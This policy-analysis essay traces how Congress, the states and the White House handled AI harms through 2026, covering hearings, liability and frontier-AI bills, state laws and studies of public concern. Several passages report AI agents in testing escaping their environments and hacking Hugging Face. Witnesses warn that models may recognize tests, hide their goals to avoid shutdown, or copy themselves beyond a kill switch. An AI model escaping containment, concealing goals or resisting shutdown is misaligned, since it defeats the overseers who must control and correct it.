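A House Oversight subcommittee held an informal roundtable on April 16 with executives, academics and companies that use AI. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members raising different worries. One asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another about fake pornography. A Virginia Republican feared that an AI system might refuse a lethal military order on moral grounds, while an Arizona Democrat objected to the use of AI in the war with Iran. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded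 a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill anyone off, but he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research.

### The turn in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lawmakers now had a real incident to consider instead of a hypothetical future system. Hawley wrote to Altman that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and had let the tests continue, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Similar accusations had earlier turned senators against Facebook and General Motors.

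In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling" with human lives. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Sanders had scheduled nobody from an AI company. Schumer's forums were also closed, but he had given executives prominent seats.

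On September 30 Hawley held a public hearing of his subcommittee on disaster management, part of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Altman declined an invitation, which OpenAI said had arrived only the previous Friday. The full committee, under an earlier name, had heard from the L0pht hackers in 1998.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He warned that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. He thought it was getting harder to notice when a model pursues its own goals, because models increasingly recognize tests, people can read less of their reasoning, and they are becoming very good at hacking. He asked Congress to require more openness from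 the industry. He also wanted companies to cut the share of their computing power used in the race to automate research from around half to perhaps 10 percent.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, warned that future models might hide their aims to avoid being shut down. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn wanted a law requiring companies to let independent researchers work inside them during development. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, discussed who should pay. The panel also included Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems from hackers.

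Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes what each senator emphasized. The table sets that beside the nearest testimony.

| Senator | What the senator emphasized | Nearest warning or proposal from a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Republican, chairman) | Making companies pay when their agents cause damage | Ohm: liability without proof of fault for serious injuries or deaths |
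| Rick Scott (Republican) | Staying competitive with China | Kokotajlo: slowing American companies could also slow China's advances |
| Joni Ernst (Republican) | Uses in policing and the military, and not falling behind China | Kokotajlo: companies could build misaligned systems into the military |
| Ashley Moody (Republican) | Fraud, harm to children, reporting of incidents | Kokotajlo: companies should have to disclose their incident logs |
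| Andy Kim (Democrat) | The weakness of voluntary promises | Hobbhahn: a legal requirement for outside researchers inside companies |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal testing for dangers that include loss of control | Hobbhahn: models could learn to conceal their goals |

Most of the witnesses agreed that companies will lose the ability to control their most advanced systems. Of the six senators, Blumenthal came closest to discussing this. Hawley doubted that AI would cause human extinction, and his examples of the danger were a hospital emergency room that crashes and a bank whose customers cannot reach their money. He described an AI agent as a product whose maker should be responsible for it, much as Nader had described a car.

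Hawley wanted to make sure that companies could be held liable, whereas the laws of 1957 and 1999 had limited their liability. Ohm explained that existing criminal law might not be enough, because hacking statutes usually require proof of intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote for people. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but they would pay only after the damage was done, so it would address Kokotajlo's fear only if a company expected to survive the accident and be sued.

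Five days later, the New York City Council questioned three former insiders, two of whom it had subpoenaed. The council was considering a package of AI bills, and this was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. A city council cannot govern frontier AI nationally, but this one gave the warning a fuller public hearing than most congressional committees had.

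Lawmakers still discussed AI's benefits as well as possible catastrophe. On December 1 a House subcommittee met to discuss how AI is "improving American lives" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Senate Democrats, who had won a majority in November, were looking for a way to pass safeguards quickly. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes one suggestion, a special committee on AI. The House committee on China could only investigate, so it would matter a great deal whether this one could write bills.

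### Which committee heard about which harm

| Date | Body | Leading harm or theme | Main witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Disinformation and lost jobs | Two companies, one academic |
| July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Biological attacks and loss of control | One company, two academics |
| November 2023 | Senate Homeland Security | Inequality and loss of rights | Three academics |
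| June 2024 | Joint Economic Committee | Slow growth and overregulation | Think tanks, a dean, a national laboratory |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Falling behind China | Four companies |
| June 2025 | House committee on China | Falling behind China | One company, two policy specialists |
| September 2025 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Suicide and self-harm among children | Three parents, two child specialists |
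| March 2026 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Slow adoption of useful AI | Three companies, one think tank |
| April 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee | No single harm | Executives, academics, policy specialists |
| September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Attacks by AI agents and loss of control | Three safety organizations, a law professor, a security firm |
| October 2026 | New York City Council | Loss of control | Three former insiders, four companies |

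These are prominent examples out of many hearings, so counting the rows would prove little. It is more useful to look at which committees heard about which harms, and the pattern mostly fits what the nuclear case suggested. Commerce panels heard about growth, the China committee about China, and a crime subcommittee about children who had died. Loss of control came up before panels on privacy, then China, then disaster management, and finally before a city council, but no committee of Congress made it a permanent subject.

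The witnesses only partly fit the patterns found in earlier studies of testimony. Academics filled six of the nine seats at the three hearings of 2023 and few afterward, as Dye's work would predict. No union official was a main witness at any congressional hearing in the table. Most of those hearings had no bill before them, and Ban and colleagues found fewer unions at such hearings. Safety organizations were a new kind of witness, which study the dangers as academics do but depend on access that companies can refuse. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had given METR six days on its premises to investigate one of several incidents.

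### Does public concern reach lawmakers?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether lawmakers pick up the public's interest in AI. He compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI, sent from 2017 through 2019, with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 articles in the *New York Times*. He measured how often each source framed AI in terms of economic innovation, ethics (including bias, rights and safety), and competition with other countries.

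When public messages about AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of normal week-to-week variation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages that week than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. A comparable rise in Congress's messages went with an increase of only 2 percent in the public's.

The effect depended on the frame. It was 20 percent for innovation, 13 percent for ethics, which could be due to chance, and close to zero for competition. Members seem to have followed the public on AI and the economy but taken their ideas about China from elsewhere. Schiff suggests that politicians may listen only to what suits them, or that the public may have cared more about the economic side.

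The study covers the years before ChatGPT, and Twitter users are not a representative sample of voters. It measures messages, which take a politician almost no effort, while a hearing takes staff work and a day of members' time. It also has no separate category for catastrophic risk, and it can't rule out that an event influenced both groups at once. The events of 2026 strongly suggest this possibility, since the Senate held its hearing on loss of control within three months of the July breach.

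Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. Among adults under 35, it rose from 40 to 55 percent in two years. But Budd held his "Less Hype" hearing in the middle of that rise, so public concern alone did not decide what committees discussed.

In November 2026 exit polls, which asked about AI and data centers together, 56 percent of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Seventy-six percent of voters opposed a new data center in their own community, and voters in 46 of 47 places passed local ballot measures to restrict data centers. A senator could use those results to justify hearings on the risk of losing control of AI or, just as easily, on land, water and electric bills.

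## Which AI harms have reached bills and laws

By early December 2026, three and a half years after Sam Altman suggested to senators that the government license AI models, Congress had passed no law on the companies that build frontier AI. It had acted against one use of AI, making fake nude pictures of people. Three states had passed laws on frontier developers, and bills were pending in both chambers of Congress.

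### Fake nude pictures

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including pictures made with AI. The penalties are heavier when the victim is a minor. Websites that host users' posts must remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill after a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. Berry then campaigned for the law, and the House passed it 409–2.

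The act had advantages that most AI bills lack. Lawmakers could meet a victim, they already regarded publishing private pictures as wrong, and a regulator was available. The act also puts duties only on the person who posts a picture and the site that hosts it, not on the companies whose software makes the pictures.

### What the bills in Congress would do

The longest list of harms is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. According to Roll Call, the bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These could include loss of control, foreign adversaries weaponizing a system, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

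The bill would probably not deal with these harms equally. The department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so its staff can test in a laboratory whether a model would help someone build a bomb or try to escape from a test environment, but not whether employers will replace clerks with it after its release. The clause on labor markets would therefore probably produce reports, while the clauses on weapons and control could produce a finding that a particular model is dangerous. A year after introducing the bill, the two senators were still asking for a vote. They told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

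Hawley introduced his second bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, around the time of his September 2026 hearing. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that it would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Hawley said that companies would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. To prove recklessness, a victim normally has to show that the company ignored a risk it knew about, so winning a case would be harder than under the liability without fault that Paul Ohm recommended at the hearing. A week later Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Both plans would extend liability,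 unlike the 1957 reactor law, which capped it.

The strongest proposal had no published text when Reuters reported its outline in September. Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), the bill would give developers a duty of care, as in the Kids Online Safety Act, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

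Before 1962, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act within 60 days. A similar default for AI models would make the government's power to block them much weaker than it sounds.

The catastrophes the senators described mostly involved weapons. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could help with such weapons or with sophisticated cyberattacks. Rozen attributes part of the pressure on Congress to AI agents that had departed from their instructions and hacked outside systems, but none of the senators she quotes named loss of control as a risk the bill would cover.

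Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also disagreed about who would run the tests. Cruz had scheduled a markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess. He cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

On October 7 Cantwell published her own plan. It has six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that the plan calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Cantwell would still have to turn the outline into a bill.

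In March, Cantwell said she wanted a federal standard that would assure consumers, businesses and communities that AI was safe, be "respectful of people's work" and protect national security, as AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) reported. By October she put catastrophe first, though the plan still covered the other harms. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July probably explains much of the change.

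In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan have been promoting the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. One of the first terms the July 22 text defines is an acceptable level of "catastrophic risk mitigation". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a narrower bill that would require companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can use. Their bill deals most directly with loss of control, but a switch works only if people notice the problem in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere.

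House Democrats disagree about how much AI regulation to seek. In June a leading Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes the party as split between compromise and sweeping rules. Trahan has tried both approaches, working with a Republican on the FRONTIER Act and proposing her own liability plan.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in September that the House would do nothing on AI before the election, and warned against smothering American innovation. President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world "is a HOAX". Democrats, who will control Congress from January, argue that the speed of AI development demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). They will still need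 60 Senate votes for most bills, and Trump's signature.

### What the executive branch did without a law

The Trump administration has restrained AI companies more than Congress has. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models for up to 30 days before release. That month the administration also restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI, an advocacy group that wants a federal law, treats these steps as regulation in practice in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) takes a similar view, although the order says it does not require licensing.

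Outsiders can't easily say which harms the framework covers, because the government has kept it secret. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) notes that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it. A congressional bill, by contrast, has a public text and usually some testimony, so anyone can ask why it omits a harm.

On September 29, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump and signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". The commitment has no legal force, as Trump acknowledged by calling it "morally binding". Carmakers who made a similar promise about free repairs broke it within two years.

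The same day, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a White House task force on the subject. In October Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to him and the White House science adviser, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). If the choice of chair matters as much in the White House as it does in Congress, the task force will pay more attention to foreign powers and cyberattacks than to lost jobs.

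### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists three ways this could happen: a model could give expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

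SB 53 covers loss of control, which no federal law does. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise alarms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

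All three laws mainly make companies disclose what they are doing. A developer could publish an alarming but accurate safety framework, comply with the disclosure rules, and still release the model. A $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The reports would probably matter more than the fines, because they could give lawmakers the kind of document that Frances Haugen had to copy in secret.

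### Why state committees did not mention what state laws name

A study of state officials' writing about AI seems to contradict these laws. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran up to 64 searches per state for official committees set up to study AI. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. The reports date from 2020 to 2025 and run from 5 to 100 pages.

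The researchers compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic. For each of the repository's 24 kinds of risk, they calculated the share of reports and the share of those documents that mentioned it.

| Risk | Share of the literature | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
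| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The study's text gives 13 percent for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16 percent. Only 16 percent matches a whole number of reports (three).

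The comparison is somewhat unfair to the states. Scholars selected the works in the literature because they classify AI risks, so these works contain long lists of them, while a committee report may spend most of its pages on how agencies should buy software. The researchers acknowledge this difference, but it can't explain the zero, since they counted even passing mentions and found none in any of the 18 reports.

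They also scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. On government services, the reports together earned 30 of 36 possible points for benefits and 21 for risks. The reports mentioned no risks in agriculture. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups, which may have affected how the state's report weighed benefits against risks.

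The study and the laws are compatible, mainly because different people wrote the laws and the reports. The California report in the study's sample is a 2023 paper on the state government's use of generative AI. SB 53 drew on a different report. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the largest models and asked a group of scholars for advice on frontier AI, and that report followed. New York had no report in the sample. Illinois published its report in 2024, two years before SB 315 and well before OpenAI's agents broke out.

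The committees also had other assignments. Fifteen of the 18 reports gave responsible governance as a motive, 11 gave economic growth, and ten gave better government operations. A legislature can pass a law without its AI committee's agreement, and a sponsor can take up a harm the committee never discussed. The study is good evidence of what state officials generally had in mind before 2026, but no one could have used it to predict which state would regulate frontier AI.

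Forty-four percent of the reports mentioned inequality or worse jobs, but none of the three frontier laws addresses either.

### Who overrides whom

State laws are the main binding rules on frontier developers, so a federal law overriding them could undo much of what lawmakers have achieved. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and threatened to withhold federal money to enforce it. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then offered a five-year version, which Cantwell said "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). Congress rejected the moratorium. That September Cruz proposed a "light-touch" federal framework that could override state rules, and a draft bill to create a "sandbox" in which companies could try out AI products under relaxed rules (Roll Call,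 *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025).

A narrower proposal in the 2026 Senate talks would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing biological or nuclear weapons. It would directly affect the three frontier laws but might not affect state laws on chatbots and children.

Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework is worth having only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The three frontier laws are similar enough that the cost of complying with all of them is probably modest so far. A stronger argument for federal control is that judging whether a model could help build a weapon requires both a nuclear weapons laboratory and access to classified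 intelligence, and no state has either.

Opponents have tended to respond by citing harms to children rather than weapons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media* quotes Cantwell saying at a hearing on screen time that Congress "cannot tell states to stand down from protecting their kids". Her argument is persuasive against a general moratorium but has little bearing on a clause confined to weapons. The better objection to that clause is that if Congress overrode SB 53 with a duty of care that the government then failed to enforce, developers would face fewer rules than they do now.

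### Counting the measures

The table marks the harms that each statute or proposal addresses. "Consumers" covers people who lose money, services or fair competition, including victims of hacking. The table leaves out the president's orders and the companies' commitment because neither went through a legislature. It includes the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, a month after parents testified about chatbots and suicide. The bill would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

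| Measure | Catastrophe | Consumers | Jobs | Children | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | | | | | |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | | | | Yes | |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | | | | |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | | | | |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | | | | |
| *Total enacted* | *3* | *0* | *0* | *1* | *0* |
| **Proposed in Congress** | | | | | |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
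| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | | Yes | | | |
| GUARD Act | | | | Yes | |
| Senate duty of care talks | Yes | | | | |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | | | | |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | | | | |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch bill | Yes | | | | |
| CLAIM Act | | Yes | | | |
| Cruz's sandbox bill | | | | | Yes |
| *Total proposed* | *5* | *3* | *1* | *1* | *2* |

Some of these marks are debatable. The Take It Down Act protects adults as well as children. Cruz's bill is meant to speed up innovation, so it belongs under China only if the harm he has in mind is falling behind. Two of the five proposals on catastrophe, Cantwell's framework and the Senate talks, were not bills when senators made them public.

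Catastrophe leads both lists partly because they cover the most prominent measures on frontier AI. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, states had enacted more than 131 AI-related laws by 2024, before any of the three laws on frontier developers. A count of every state law would rank catastrophe well below more ordinary concerns. The table also understates attention to children because it omits bills on social media in general.

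Job loss received the least attention in these measures relative to how much lawmakers heard about it. Blumenthal called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare in 2023, but the measures address it only with the phrase "healthy labor markets". None of them funds retraining, which would normally come through a spending bill. More surprisingly, none places any duty on employers.

In the debate over these bills, China has been cited mostly as a reason to leave AI companies alone. The table omits the harm voters cared about in November, data centers in their own communities, though PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked Democrats' bills to voters' worries about local effects. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a bill for the next Congress that would cover data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

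### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The number of measures on catastrophe strengthens an old complaint. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. In September 2026 Wimbish and Dayen asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why lawmakers were panicking when they could use existing laws. They also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because the companies were spending so much money.

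Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
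4. It leads politicians to write legislation about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes now. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Executives were also prominent in policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. In 2024, OpenAI employees alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep them from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company that benefits from alarm would have little reason to do. Against the second premise, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since a rule aimed at current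 harms may also reduce future ones. They accept that there are some tradeoffs. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

Their case on legislation has weakened. They argued that politicians were not preoccupied with the future, citing Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. Most of the prominent federal proposals now concern catastrophe too, which makes the fourth effect much more plausible, though the incidents of 2026 contributed more to this shift than talk did. One of the seven philosophers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Even if the fourth effect is real, it would not establish the conclusion, because lawmakers can write bills about the future without neglecting the present.

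Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results. Participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment.

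Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. There was no such effect in the third and largest experiment. Whatever people read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

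These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. But they tested nobody in Congress, and participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas a committee chair has a limited number of days for markups and has to choose between bills. Public concern may also influence lawmakers less than one would expect. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If lawmakers had followed those results, the table would include many more bills on jobs.

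In Congress, the clearest sign of crowding out is that Cruz postponed a session on AI legislation to make time for child safety, a present concern. A safety bill is more likely to weaken protection against present harms through its preemption clause than by drawing attention away from them. The negotiators described a clause limited to certain risks from AI models. But if companies persuaded them to preempt all state AI laws in exchange for a duty to prevent catastrophe, the bill would also override state rules on deepfakes, hiring and children's chatbots.
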